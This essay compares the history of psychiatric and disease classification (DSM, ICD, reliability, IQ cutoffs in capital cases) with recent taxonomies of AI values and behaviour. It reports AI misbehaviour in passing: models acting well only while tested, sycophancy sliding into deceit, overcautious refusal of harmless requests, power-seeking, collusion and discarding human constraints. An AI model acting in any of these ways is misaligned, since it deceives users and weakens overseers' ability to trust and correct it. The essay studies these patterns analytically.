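# What disputes over psychiatric and disease classification predict for official taxonomies of AI values and behavior

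## How medicine classifies disorders, and why the manuals changed

Two classifications shape how doctors record mental illness. The American Psychiatric Association (APA) publishes the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders (DSM), which covers only mental disorders and gives criteria for diagnosing each one. The World Health Organization (WHO) maintains the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which assigns codes to diseases and injuries of every kind, including mental disorders. The current editions are DSM-5, published in 2013 with a text revision in 2022, and ICD-11, which took effect in 2022, though many countries still use ICD-10.

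The manuals that classify diseases and psychiatric disorders began as lists for governments to count deaths and asylum inmates. Insurers, courts and drug regulators later came to rely on them too. Researchers and governments are now classifying the values and behavior of artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and some of their lists already determine what a developer must test or report. Medicine went through this change first and left a long record of the problems that followed. Whether AI lists will cause the same problems depends on what caused them in medicine.

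### Lists made for counting

The ICD grew out of death certificates. In fifteenth-century Italy, city boards of health refused a burial permit until someone filed a certificate with the dead person's name, age and cause of death, as Moriyama, Loy and Robb-Smith recount in *History of the Statistical Classification of Diseases and Causes of Death* (2011). London began its weekly Bills of Mortality in 1532. There the causes came from "searchers", women who viewed the body and consulted a physician in difficult cases. Nobody could compare such records across countries until doctors shared a list of causes. The list eventually adopted was drawn up by the French statistician Jacques Bertillon in 1893 and had 161 entries. WHO took charge with the Sixth Revision in 1948, which also extended the list from causes of death to illnesses that people survive. The Pan American Health Organization's notice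 *International Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision* (1995) puts the number of entries in ICD-10 at 2,036.

The DSM has a similar origin. The US Census Bureau wanted to estimate how common mental disorders were for the 1920 census, and in 1918 the APA's forerunner produced a Statistical Manual for the Use of Institutions for the Insane. According to Surís, Holliday and North (2016), in *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*, the manual listed 21 disorders, 19 of them psychotic, as one would expect of a list made for asylums. American psychiatrists largely ignored it through ten editions. By the 1950s the country had five official systems, including separate ones for the Army, the Navy and the prisons. To replace them all, the APA sent drafts to 520 psychiatrists, received 241 replies and published the first DSM in 1952.

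A census has to put each person in one category, so the first DSM did not allow a patient to have two diagnoses, and ICD statisticians had to write rules for choosing a single cause of death when someone died with several diseases. DSM-II dropped the ban on second diagnoses in 1968. *Diagnosing the context is as important as diagnosing the individual* (2025) describes both editions as thin books that served mainly administrative purposes, and they had little effect on how psychiatrists treated patients.

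### Why psychiatrists disagreed

DSM-II described disorders such as schizophrenia and mania briefly and gave few rules for deciding which one a patient had. *How "mood‐incongruent psychosis" was included under affective disorders in the DSM‐III* attributes this to the psychoanalysts who dominated the drafting committee. They believed that symptoms disguised an underlying conflict, so they had little interest in sorting patients by symptoms. Many of the descriptions also assumed a cause. DSM-I had called depression a "depressive reaction", meaning a response to stress, which left clinicians who doubted that theory without a neutral term.

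*The Development of the Feighner Criteria* describes studies, beginning in 1949, in which two psychiatrists diagnosing the same patients agreed hardly more often than chance. In 1953 the APA held a conference on how to evaluate psychiatric treatments. By the end, participants admitted that nobody could judge whether treatments worked, because the field had no standard criteria for diagnosis or recovery.

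The best-known demonstration came from a comparison of the United States and Britain. In 1961 the statistician Morton Kramer published hospital figures in which the rate of first admissions for schizophrenia was about 50 percent higher in the United States than in England and Wales. First admissions for manic-depressive illness (now bipolar disorder) were nine times as frequent in England and Wales as in the United States. *Evaluation of Clinical Phenomena in Psychiatry*, which reports these figures, notes that a true difference of that size would be a major clue to what causes schizophrenia, but that doctors in the two countries might instead be using the diagnostic terms differently.

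The US-UK Diagnostic Project was designed to tell these explanations apart. Cooper et al. took consecutive admissions to an American state hospital and an English mental hospital, and had the project's own psychiatrists diagnose everyone independently of the hospital staff. The project's diagnoses differed much less between the two hospitals than the staff's did, which suggested that the patients were more alike than the statistics implied. Some of the gap remained, and the researchers concluded in 1969 that there were also real clinical differences between the two groups of patients. Retellings of the study often omit this finding.

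A second method was to show psychiatrists in both countries the same patients. Kendell and his coworkers played videotaped interviews with eight patients, three American and five English, to large audiences of trained psychiatrists. Because the tapes were the same, any difference between the audiences had to come from the psychiatrists. They disagreed severely about some patients. The American concept of schizophrenia included part of what the British called depression, along with substantial parts of mania, neurosis and personality disorder. Eight patients are too few to show how often this happened in ordinary practice, but they are enough to show that the two groups used the word differently. A scientist who looked for the cause of schizophrenia in the New York way of life would largely have been studying how local psychiatrists used the term.

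So the manuals were not serving their original purpose. In 1975, Kramer observed in *Some Perspectives on the Role of Biostatistics and Epidemiology* that no country had systematic annual figures on how common mental disorders were. He wrote that one of the main obstacles was that nobody could assign cases to categories with high reliability.

Meanwhile, diagnosis had begun to matter more for treatment. *Towards a genuinely medical model for psychiatric nosology* points to new drugs that helped some kinds of patients and not others. Lithium, for instance, works well against mania but poorly against schizophrenia. An American with mania who was misdiagnosed with schizophrenia could miss the treatment most likely to help.

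### The checklist of 1980

The remedy came from a small group at Washington University in St. Louis, led by Eli Robins, Samuel Guze and George Winokur, who thought psychiatry should define its disorders by explicit, testable rules. They and their colleagues published a first set in 1972, known as the Feighner criteria after the lead author. The rules were so strict that Guze and colleagues found as many as a third of their cases fitted no specific diagnosis and had to be recorded as "undiagnosed psychiatric illness". Robert Spitzer, a New York psychiatrist, expanded the set for research use. He then led the next revision of the manual and used the same approach in DSM-III, which the APA published in 1980.

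DSM-III's entry for a major depressive episode shows what changed. The patient must have a low mood or have lost interest in nearly all usual activities, and must also have at least four of eight listed symptoms nearly every day for at least two weeks. These symptoms include poor appetite or weight change, disturbed sleep, loss of energy, feelings of worthlessness and thoughts of death. The diagnosis does not apply if something else, such as a physical brain disorder or ordinary grief after a death, accounts for the symptoms. Clinicians no longer need to share a theory of depression to apply these criteria, though they may still disagree over whether a patient's sleep is disturbed.

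If a diagnosis requires low mood and at least four of eight other symptoms, two patients can both qualify while having only low mood in common.

DSM-III's drafters also left out causes, with a few exceptions. Post-traumatic stress disorder, new in that edition, requires a traumatic event, and the exclusion for grief is a judgment about cause. Psychoanalysts, biologists and behaviorists held incompatible views of where mental illness comes from, so a manual based on one view would have lost the support of the other groups. Surís and colleagues add the scientific argument that an untested assumption about cause may be wrong and lead to the wrong treatment, whereas defining disorders by symptoms lets researchers test rival causes on the same group of patients. As a result, the manual describes disorders without explaining them. In WBHM's January 2026 public radio report *It's the foundation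 of psychiatric diagnosis*, Maria Oquendo, who chairs the APA committee now planning the next edition, calls this perhaps the most salient criticism of the DSM.

The reform also led the ICD to move toward the American criteria, although the APA had revised DSM-II partly to bring it closer to the ICD and had planned to do the same with DSM-III. The two classifications now overlap heavily. An American clinician usually diagnoses by the DSM's criteria and then reports the diagnosis with an ICD code, which the DSM lists beside the diagnosis.

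### Reliability and validity

DSM-III aimed for reliability, the degree to which different raters, or the same rater on two occasions, give the same case the same label. A diagnosis of bipolar disorder is reliable if two doctors who interview the same patient a week apart usually agree on whether she has it. Validity is the degree to which a category or measure captures what it is said to capture. A pregnancy test is valid if the women who test positive are pregnant and the women who test negative are not.

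A measurement can be reliable and still be wrong. Suppose a bathroom scale reads five kilograms too heavy. A man who weighs 70 kilograms sees 75 every morning, and his wife reads the same number off the dial. No number of repeated readings will expose the error, so someone has to test the scale with a known weight.

Most mental disorders have no known biological marker that a test can detect. Alzheimer's disease is an exception, with blood and spinal-fluid tests that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. Depression and schizophrenia are constructs, properties that nobody can observe directly and that clinicians infer from what a person says and does. (An AI system's honesty is also a construct.) The American Psychiatric Association's definition of a mental disorder, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Disorder (Illness)* (2019), requires a dysfunction in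 the processes underlying mental life. The diagnostic checklists mostly record symptoms, so clinicians have to infer the dysfunction from them.

Robins and Guze knew this and proposed indirect tests. A valid diagnosis should have a distinct clinical picture and clear borders with other disorders. The disorder should run in families, show up in laboratory findings, and follow a similar course across patients. They conceded that the laboratory findings would require better biology.

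Reliability still matters. If doctors cannot agree on who has a disorder, a study of "patients with the disorder" covers a mixed group and will not reveal a common cause or treatment response. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* makes this argument but also warns that agreement is not enough. Doctors can agree very well on who has a fever, yet people with fevers do not all have the same disease. Homosexuality was one of the fourteen conditions in the Feighner criteria, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Feighner Criteria for Psychiatric Diagnosis*. Clinicians could presumably have agreed quite well on which patients were homosexual, but their agreement would not have been evidence that homosexuality is an illness.

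Researchers disagree about how much the reform improved reliability. *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses* credits explicit criteria with improving it dramatically, at least in research settings where clinicians follow a structured interview. Reliability looks worse in everyday practice. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) gave written cases to 1,038 doctors in 19 countries, and any two doctors chose the same ICD-10 diagnosis only about 55 percent of the time.

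### Description and consequence

A descriptive taxonomy is a list of categories that people use to describe and compare cases, with no consequence attached to a label. Bertillon's list was close to this, since a clerk's choice of one cause of death over another affected only a statistical table. A regulatory yardstick is a taxonomy whose labels or scores decide a legal duty, a payment, an approval or a penalty. When an insurer pays for one diagnosis and refuses another, the diagnosis has become part of a yardstick, even if the wording of the list hasn't changed. Moriyama and colleagues describe this change in the ICD, which began as a tool for statistics and is now also used by hospitals for medical billing. A list of the values that raters find in a chatbot's answers could also become a yardstick if a regulator required a certain score.

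Even early records of causes of death were tied to regulation. The Italian boards of health that collected them also imposed quarantine and ordered fumigation where people had died, so a family may have cared a good deal whether the certificate gave plague as the cause. Description can also do harm without any rule attached. The 1840 US census was the first to try to count the "insane", and its published results, as the American Psychiatric Association Foundation's *The U.S. Census of 1840* notes, showed alarming numbers of mentally ill Black people in the states without slavery. Defenders of slavery were quick to use the figures. The physician Edward Jarvis soon showed that the figures were badly wrong, since some towns had reported insane Black residents but no Black residents at all.

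Still, the distinction helps in sorting complaints. Psychiatrists in New York and London disagreed about schizophrenia when little depended on the manual's wording, so their disagreement came from the categories and the way doctors had learned them. A hospital, by contrast, has a financial reason to skew its coding only once the codes determine its fees, and clearer criteria alone would not remove that incentive. Some cases will be mixed, because uses also change the categories. Moriyama and colleagues, for example, expect the ICD to keep expanding as its nonstatistical uses grow. Anyone applying medicine's lessons to AI therefore has to ask whether each problem came from the categories or from how people used them.

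## The lists of AI values and behavior now in use

Clerks using Bertillon's list sorted only deaths, one per certificate, but the people now making lists for AI sort values, behaviors, harms and defects. Suppose a man shows a chatbot a poor business plan and the chatbot calls it brilliant. A researcher who studies values might file the answer under "encouragement", while one who studies behavior would note that the model flatters users. A regulator might care only about the harm if the man invests his savings in the plan and loses them. An engineer would look for the defect that caused the answer, such as a training method that rewarded whatever users liked to hear.

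These four things don't always occur together. Good teachers also express encouragement, so the value label doesn't show that anything went wrong. Flattery does no harm if the man ignores it, while an honest, accurate answer can do great harm if someone uses it to hurt people. Two models may flatter users for different reasons and need different fixes. In medicine, a fever, the infection that causes it and the death that may follow are also distinct, and a table that mixed all three would count some patients three times.

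Six lists from 2025 and 2026 classify AI values and behavior in different ways. Two of them, a European code and a Chinese standard, have official status. The other four come from researchers, who mostly hope that developers and auditors will adopt them.

### Values counted in conversations

The longest list covers expressed values, which are considerations about what is good or worth doing that a rater finds in an AI system's answers, with no claim about what lies inside the system. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) collected such values from conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by their employer, Anthropic. Earlier researchers had often given models questionnaires written for people, such as personality tests. Huang and colleagues doubted that a chatbot's extraversion score means much, so they started from what Claude wrote to its users.

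The researchers took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025. Many of these left little room for values because the user only wanted a fact. To filter them out, a small Claude model rated each conversation on a four-point scale that ran from "What's the capital of France?" to "Should I become a vegetarian?", and the researchers kept the conversations rated in the upper half. That left 308,210 conversations, or 44 percent of the sample.

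A larger Claude model then read each conversation and named the values that the assistant expressed, using one to four words for each. Its instructions covered both values the assistant stated outright and values implied by its choices, such as steering a user away from a request. The researchers illustrate the procedure with public ChatGPT conversations. In one, a user demanded proof that Islam forbids currency trading, and the chatbot described both sides of the debate and recommended asking a scholar. The model extracted "epistemic humility", "religious respect", "neutrality" and "deference to expertise". In another, a user wanted a shorter title for a listing of fake desserts, and the model found "helpfulness", "efficiency", "clarity" and "practical competence". When instructed to count only values the assistant had stated explicitly, the model found none in the dessert conversation,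 so the number of values found depends a good deal on how much the rater may infer.

The model produced 3,307 different labels across the sample and found about four values per conversation. The most frequent were "helpfulness", in 23.4 percent of conversations, "professionalism" (22.9), "transparency" (17.4), "clarity" (16.6) and "thoroughness" (14.3). These five made up nearly a quarter of the values recorded. Three quarters of the labels appeared less than 0.04 percent of the time.

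The researchers then arranged the labels in a tree. Software converted each label into a list of numbers, with similar lists for labels of similar meaning, and grouped the labels whose lists were most alike. A language model proposed names for the groups, removed duplicates, moved each label to the best-fitting group and renamed the groups to fit their contents. The researchers repeated these steps to combine the groups into larger ones. Finally, people read every group and rewrote the names that were unclear or wrong.

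The researchers chose the number of levels and the number of top groups in advance. If there are $n_{base}$ labels at the bottom, $n_{top}$ groups at the top and $L$ levels in all, the procedure aims to shrink each level by the same factor:

$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}} = \left(\frac{n_{top}}{n_{base}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}$$

With 3,307 labels at the bottom, five groups at the top and four levels in all, each level would have about 0.115 times as many entries as the one below it, or roughly 380 groups, then 44, then five. The published tree has 266, 26 and five groups at those levels, presumably because the model merged duplicates.

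The five top groups, or domains, are practical values such as efficiency (31.4 percent of all values recorded); epistemic values, which concern knowledge and reasoning (22.2 percent); social values (21.4 percent); protective values such as safety (13.9 percent); and personal values such as autonomy (11.1 percent). The researchers set the number of domains to five in their software, so the grouping is not evidence that AI values naturally divide into these five kinds.

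If a user asks for a prayer and Claude writes one, the researchers' definition counts this as Claude expressing "religious devotion", since devotion shaped the words. But Huang and colleagues concede that writing a prayer on request differs from endorsing it, and that marketing copy raises the same problem. Part of the list therefore records what users wanted Claude to write.

The rater was itself a Claude model, which may also have affected the results. Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful, and the researchers warn that a Claude model may be predisposed to notice helpfulness, the most frequent label. They say it may also be better at recognizing the principles behind another Claude model's answers. Six people checked the results for 80 conversations and accepted the model's labels for Claude's values in 98.8 percent of cases, though approving a plausible list is easier than producing the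 same list independently. The data also cover only one company's chatbot for one week.

Rare labels on the list, such as "dominance" and "amorality", have already helped the researchers find users who might have got around Claude's safeguards. The researchers passed these leads to safety teams.

### Disorders on the medical pattern

Three other lists describe what goes wrong with AI systems in language borrowed from psychiatry. The most elaborate, *Psychopathia Machinalis* (Watson and Hessami, 2025), proposes 32 dysfunctions. Watson and Hessami began with failures that AI researchers already recognized, then collected public incidents from laboratory reports, blogs and journalism, and grouped these by theme. They modeled the overall arrangement on psychiatry. The 32 entries fall on seven axes, which cover failures of knowledge, reasoning, alignment with human intentions, self-concept, tool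 use, resistance to harmful ideas, and basic values. Watson and Hessami stress that the comparison with mental illness is an analogy and that they don't think machines suffer.

One entry is Hypertrophic Superego Syndrome, in which a model becomes so rigidly moral that it stops being useful. The list's examples include an incident from February 2024, when Google's Gemini image tool responded to requests for Vikings with pictures of Black and Asian warriors. The list's appendix gives this syndrome as one of three possible diagnoses for the incident. News coverage is good evidence of what the tool drew but much weaker evidence of a syndrome, which would require the same underlying fault to cause other behavior too, such as a chatbot refusing harmless questions.

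Watson and Hessami define a disorder as a persistent pattern that goes beyond isolated errors or simple bugs, but some of their examples don't fit. In March 2023, a fault in a data cache let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. In 2012, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. The appendix offers a choice of diagnoses for each case, although an engineer would call both bugs. The list also includes predicted disorders, such as Übermenschal Ascendancy, in which an AI system discards human constraints as obsolete. Watson and Hessami expected disorders of that kind mainly in systems that were hypothetical when they wrote, and they call their framework partly speculative.

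*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) lists only five syndromes but copies DSM-III (1980) more closely. Jeong, a physician who works in an engineering department, gives each syndrome a checklist of required features and alternative explanations to rule out, and requires measurable impairment of the model's performance. Two syndromes concern deception. One covers models that behave well only while being tested, and the other covers a slide from flattery into deceit. A third describes sudden collapse as a model's resources run out, and a fourth describes a model too rigid to adapt.

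The fifth, which Jeong calls the flagship diagnosis, is Shell-Core Conflict Syndrome. The "core" is the model's trained parameters, and the "shell" is everything around them, including its instructions. A model has the syndrome if its instructions conflict with its trained tendencies, its reasoning becomes inconsistent, it obeys some kinds of instruction much more than others, and it performs worse. The evidence is a single case report on Mistral 7B, a small open model. In a simulation where AI agents had to survive with limited resources, its survival rate ranged from 15 to 95 percent depending on the character it was told to play.

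Jeong first diagnosed a disorder from this result, then withdrew the diagnosis because the behavior had appeared only in a stress test. Jeong now reserves the term "confirmed disorder" for problems that show up in ordinary use, so the model in the founding case has a trait but no disorder. The same is true of the rigidity syndrome, whose typical case is a Claude model that seems to Jeong to function well. By contrast, there were many patients to describe when the DSM-III checklists were written.

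*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) is organized around cases rather than syndromes. It presents 20 case reports in a standard 13-part format adapted from medicine and sorts them into five categories. A typical entry, Clarification Aversion Syndrome, describes Hazel_OC, an AI agent that posts on Moltbook, a social platform for such agents. Over 30 days, its human partner gave it 312 instructions, 76 of them ambiguous. The agent asked no clarifying questions about those 76 and interpreted only 54 percent of them correctly. Its wrong guesses led to 51 minutes of rework for the human.

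All of these figures come from the agent's own posts, so Jeong gives the case the lowest of four grades for evidence. Eight of the 20 cases have that grade, and all eight describe Hazel_OC. Another eleven have the second grade, one has the third, and none has the fourth, which requires another research group to repeat the experiment. Jeong acknowledges that four of the conditions found in Hazel_OC may be aspects of a single one, a doubt that would also arise if a psychiatrist wrote eight case reports about one patient.

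The case with the third grade is a proper experiment. Two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a repeated game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate. Without further instructions, they cooperated in about 95 percent of rounds. Jeong then told one copy to win and be aggressive, and the other to be careful and never lose, and cooperation fell to about 20 percent. Nothing else changed between the two sets of ten matches, so the instructions must have caused most or all of such a large drop. Jeong calls the result a disorder, partly because the players did worse together than if they had cooperated. But a model that plays aggressively when told to is also following instructions, which developers usually want.

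### Causes return to the checklist

Unlike DSM-III, the AI lists modeled on medicine use causes to define their categories. Watson and Hessami include a dysfunction only if it has a plausible and distinct cause in the AI system. Jeong sorts the 20 *M-CARE* cases by mechanism and attributes seven to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards answers people rate highly. On this account, Hazel_OC asked no questions because it had learned in training that asking questions looks incompetent.

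That may be right, but perhaps the agent just lacked an explicit rule about asking for clarification. When one was added to its instructions, the rework stopped throughout a ten-day trial. A reader who favors this explanation has no neutral heading for the case. The term "depressive reaction" once caused the same difficulty.

Jeong has a reason for taking the risk, which is that similar failures can need different repairs. Two models may both state falsehoods, one because its training data contained errors and the other because its instructions push it to answer even when it lacks the information. Correcting the data would help only the first, so a list that files both under "hallucination" doesn't show which repair is needed. AI researchers can also test such explanations in a way psychiatrists can't, by changing one thing in one of two identical copies of a model and comparing the results.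 The card-sharp version of Claude Haiku shows how quickly such a test can isolate an influence. But nobody has yet run one for most of the 20 cases, so the causes stated in their headings remain hypotheses.

### Tendencies and prohibited content

The European Union's list forms part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* of July 2025, or GPAI Code, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. An appendix names ten "propensities", meaning tendencies of a model to behave in certain ways, as distinct from its ability to do so:

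1. misalignment with human intent
2. misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights
3. a tendency to use its abilities harmfully, for instance to manipulate or deceive
4. a tendency to "hallucinate", produce misinformation or obscure its sources
5. discriminatory bias
6. unreliable performance
7. "lawlessness", or acting without reasonable regard for legal duties and for people's legally protected interests
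8. "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to changes in its goals, or "power-seeking"
9. "colluding" with other AI systems
10. failing to coordinate with other AI systems, or coming into conflict with them

Separate lists in the same appendix cover 14 capabilities, 13 features of a model's setting, such as its access to tools, and four risks that every signatory must assess. These lists distinguish some things that the medical lists combine. Deception, for example, appears under capabilities as the ability to deceive, under propensities as the tendency to deceive, and under the four risks as part of "harmful manipulation", which means distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A model could have the ability without the tendency, or have both but never reach enough people to cause the harm.

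The ten propensities are still a mixed group. Unreliable performance is closer to a defect than to an inclination. Evaluators can't assess misalignment with human values until someone decides which values count, and the Code's only example is fundamental rights. To assess lawlessness, they have to ask what duties the law would impose on a person in a similar position, such as an accountant doing the model's job. The answer could differ between countries even if the model behaves the same way in each.

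The entries also overlap. A model that lies to a customer to commit fraud might belong under the first, second, third and seventh. This matters little in the Code's procedure, where a developer lists possible risks, considers the propensities and other sources that might give rise to them, and decides which risks the model actually poses. An evaluator who notices the fraud under two headings only loses some time. But if a regulator counted how many propensities each model had, the overlap would distort the result. The appendix describes its list as non-exhaustive and sets no test or threshold for any of the ten propensities.

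China's list classifies pieces of content. It is in Appendix A of *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. The standard took effect on November 1, 2025, and lists 31 types of safety risk in five groups. The drafters based it on a technical document from February 2024, which also listed 31 risks under five headings: violations of core socialist values, discrimination, commercial violations, infringement of other people's rights, and content too inaccurate or unreliable for specialized services such as medical information.

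Providers apply the list at several stages. Before they collect training data from a website or other source, they must sample that source for "illegal and unhealthy information", a term that covers the 29 risks in the first four groups. The people who label data for safety training should use all 31 risks. The people who test the finished model should also use all 31, because a sampled answer passes only if it contains none of them, and at least 90 percent of sampled answers must pass.

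A model can do well against a list of prohibited content and badly against a list of tendencies, or the reverse. A model that hid its abilities from its developers but wrote nothing prohibited would do well on the Chinese test. A model with no bad tendencies in the European sense could fail that test by accurately repeating something that Chinese law forbids. The Chinese standard does regulate some behavior outside the appendix. For example, a service must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or plainly try to elicit illegal content, and must answer all others.

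### Comparing the lists

| List | Who made it | What it classifies | Number of categories | Basis | Present use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Values in the Wild* | Huang and colleagues, at Anthropic | Values expressed in a conversation | 3,307 labels in 5 domains | 308,210 Claude conversations | Research; finding possible misuse |
| *Psychopathia Machinalis* | Watson and Hessami | Faults in an AI system's behavior | 32 dysfunctions on 7 axes | Research literature, public incidents, psychiatric analogy | Proposal for auditors and engineers |
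| *Model Medicine* | Jeong | Disorders of a model | 5 syndromes | Simulations, safety research, medical analogy | Research; one case report |
| *M-CARE* | Jeong | Individual cases | 20 cases in 5 categories | An agent's self-reports, experiments, published incidents | Format for research reports |
| GPAI Code, propensities | Expert working groups, for the EU | Tendencies of a model | 10 | Expert drafting | Signatories consider it when identifying risks |
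| GB/T 45654-2025, Appendix A | Chinese standards bodies | Training data and answers | 31 risks in 5 groups | Technical document of 2024 | Screening data; testing services |

The lists can't be compared by their number of categories. Huang and colleagues count "clarity" and "clear communication" as separate values, while a single entry in the GPAI Code covers hallucination, misinformation and hidden sources. The longer list is finer-grained, but it doesn't necessarily cover more of what can go wrong.

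A record made with one list is also hard to translate into another. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model, which had begun to flatter users and agree with false statements. *M-CARE* lists this as case 16, which Jeong attributes to training that put too much weight on pleasing users. The nearest entry in *Psychopathia Machinalis* is Parasitic Hyperempathy, in which a model puts a user's comfort ahead of the facts. A European evaluator might classify the incident as misinformation or as misalignment with human intent. Under the Chinese standard, a flattering answer would pass unless it also contained one of the 31 risks. A rater looking for expressed values might well write down "encouragement" or "emotional support", which would also be the labels for a kind and truthful answer. A researcher could not add up these records to find out whether such incidents were becoming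 more common.

Medicine's experience with diagnosis also bears on some of these lists more than others, depending on how much a rater must infer. A rater who applies the Chinese standard decides whether one text contains something prohibited, which can take judgment, but only about that text. A rater of expressed values infers somewhat more, though still only about the conversation at hand. A syndrome or a propensity is a construct, as depression is. Calling a model deceptive means claiming that its behavior in a few tests reveals how it will act in situations that nobody has tested.

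## How a descriptive list becomes a legal and financial standard

The APA is a private society that cannot make law. Yet officials and judges use its definitions to decide which care an insurer must treat fairly, what a drug company may claim on a label and, in some American states, whether the government may execute a prisoner.

The DSM gained this influence gradually. Clinicians came to share its vocabulary, and officials then copied or cited it in their rules. Some of those rules set a cutoff on a scale to decide who received a benefit or a penalty. The DSM had warned about such uses, but the warnings had little effect on people who needed a decision.

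### Adoption by reference

An official deciding who gets help for a condition has to define the condition. Citing a manual is easier than writing a definition, and easier to defend, since experts wrote the manual. Lawyers call this adoption by reference, which means that a rule gives legal effect to a document somebody else wrote.

In 2008, for example, Congress passed a mental health parity law that stops many health plans from limiting mental health care more tightly than other medical care. Plans then needed a way to tell which conditions counted as mental. Federal regulations issued in 2013 told them to follow generally recognized standards of medical practice, and gave the current DSM and the current ICD as examples. The law doesn't require plans to cover every disorder in the DSM. But because the regulations refer to the current edition, the APA can change which treatments the law protects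 by revising the DSM, without a vote in Congress.

Rule-makers can prevent this by citing a specific edition. GB/T 45654-2025, the generative AI standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, states the convention that a dated reference fixes one edition, while an undated one brings in the latest edition with all its amendments. A dated reference leaves control with the rule-makers, but they have to remember to update it.

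Drug approval also depends on the manual. A company usually tests a psychiatric drug on patients who meet the DSM's criteria for a disorder, and the approved label then names that disorder. DSM-IV, published in 1994, put premenstrual dysphoric disorder, a severe form of premenstrual distress, in an appendix of conditions that needed further study. In 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration nevertheless approved fluoxetine (Prozac) as a treatment for it. But in 2003 European regulators objected that the condition was only a research diagnosis in DSM-IV and had no entry in ICD-10, and the manufacturer removed the disorder from Prozac's product information in Europe.

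Many other offices use diagnostic criteria. The American Psychological Association, a separate body from the APA, described some of these uses in a 2025 Supreme Court brief that the APA also signed. School psychologists use the criteria for intellectual disability to decide which pupils need extra support, and clinicians use them to assess claims for Social Security and Medicaid. Between 2002 and 2013, clinicians probably assessed more than a million people for intellectual disability, while about 371 death row prisoners claimed to have it.

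In its caution about forensic use, DSM-5 warns that a clinical diagnosis fits the law's questions imperfectly, and that a person with a disorder doesn't necessarily meet a legal standard such as incompetence to stand trial. Its first example is intellectual disability. A clinician diagnoses a man with this condition to find out what help he needs, but a criminal court has to decide how much he is to blame. The caution isn't binding, however, and a court that has to rule on a man's disability may have no better definition available.

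### From "about 70" to 70

Until 2002, an American jury could take a defendant's intellectual disability into account and still recommend death. That year, in *Atkins v. Virginia*, the Supreme Court replaced this case-by-case judgment with a ban on executing anyone who has the condition. The justices relied on clinical definitions with three parts: significantly low intellectual functioning, significant trouble with everyday skills such as communication and self-care, and onset before age 18. They left the details to the states.

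The details included an IQ cutoff. IQ tests have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 70 is two standard deviations below average, and only about 2 percent of people score lower. The opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) quote two versions of the rule. The DSM edition in use at the time of *Atkins* described an IQ of "about 70 or below", while the Alabama Supreme Court, later in 2002, required "an IQ of 70 or below". The Alabama court dropped the word "about", which had given clinicians some discretion over a patient who scored 72. The Social Security Administration's disability rules accept an overall score of 70 or below, or a score of 71 to 75 if the verbal or performance part is 70 or below.

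Florida applied the line most strictly. A prisoner without a score of 70 or below could not present any other evidence of disability. Freddie Hall had seven admissible scores, all between 71 and 80. In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that the state was wrong to treat the score as final when experts would look further, and wrong to ignore the score's imprecision. *Moore v. Texas* (2017) concerned a prisoner with a score of 74. Allowing for measurement error, his IQ could have been from 69 to 79, so the Texas court had to look at how well he coped with daily life.

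Neither ruling explained what to do with several scores just above the line. Joseph Smith killed a man during a robbery in Alabama in 1997, and a judge sentenced him to death. Smith took five IQ tests over about 35 years and scored 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74. The psychologist who recorded the 72 testified that Smith's IQ could be as low as 69 or as high as 75. Smith's school had classified him as intellectually disabled in seventh grade, but he read at an eleventh-grade level on one later test.

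A federal trial court called the case close. After hearing about Smith's schooling and daily life, it found him intellectually disabled. The appeals court at first seemed to uphold this finding because the range around his lowest score extended below 70. When the Supreme Court asked it to clarify, the appeals court replied in 2024 that it had weighed all the evidence together, and it rejected any rule based on the lowest score alone.

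On May 21, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed Alabama's appeal in a 5–4 vote without deciding how courts should treat multiple scores. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability*, reports that Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett joined the three liberal justices. The ruling in Smith's favor stands, but courts have no new rule for similar cases.

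### Why clinicians distrust a bare score

Suppose a woman could take an IQ test hundreds of times without learning from it. Her scores would vary around an average, which psychologists call her true score. They estimate how much the scores would vary from the test's reliability, $r$, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more consistent tests. For a test with a standard deviation of 15, the standard error of measurement is

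$$SEM = 15\sqrt{1-r}$$

About 95 percent of her scores would fall within 1.96 standard errors of her true score. The American Psychological Association puts this margin at about five points either way for most IQ tests, which implies a standard error of about 2.6 and a reliability of about 0.97. Few psychological tests are that consistent, but if errors follow a bell curve, a person with a true score of 68 would still score above 70 about one time in six. Under Florida's old rule, one such score could have ended a prisoner's claim.

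The range of 69 to 75 around Smith's lowest score allowed for only one standard error each way. A 95 percent range would run from about 66 to 78.

Five scores should give a better estimate than one, but averaging them is a mistake. The psychologists' brief explains why with a decathlon. An athlete who comes second in every event has an average rank of second but will most likely win gold, because nobody else did so well throughout. An IQ score also expresses a rank. Scoring about 75 on five different tests is rarer than scoring 75 on one, so the combined score should be lower than the average of the five.

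A composite score corrects for this. If a person takes $k$ tests, with scores $x_i$, and every pair of tests has a correlation of $\rho$, the composite is

$$100 + \frac{\sum (x_i - 100)}{\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\rho}}$$

Smith's scores average 74.6. If his tests correlate at 0.9 and each has the usual five-point margin of error, his composite score is 73.5, with a 95 percent range of 71.2 to 75.8. If they correlate at 0.8, the composite falls to 72.3 and the range becomes 69.8 to 74.7. A modest change in the assumed correlation can therefore change whether the range includes 70. None of the three experts who testified, including the state's, calculated a composite.

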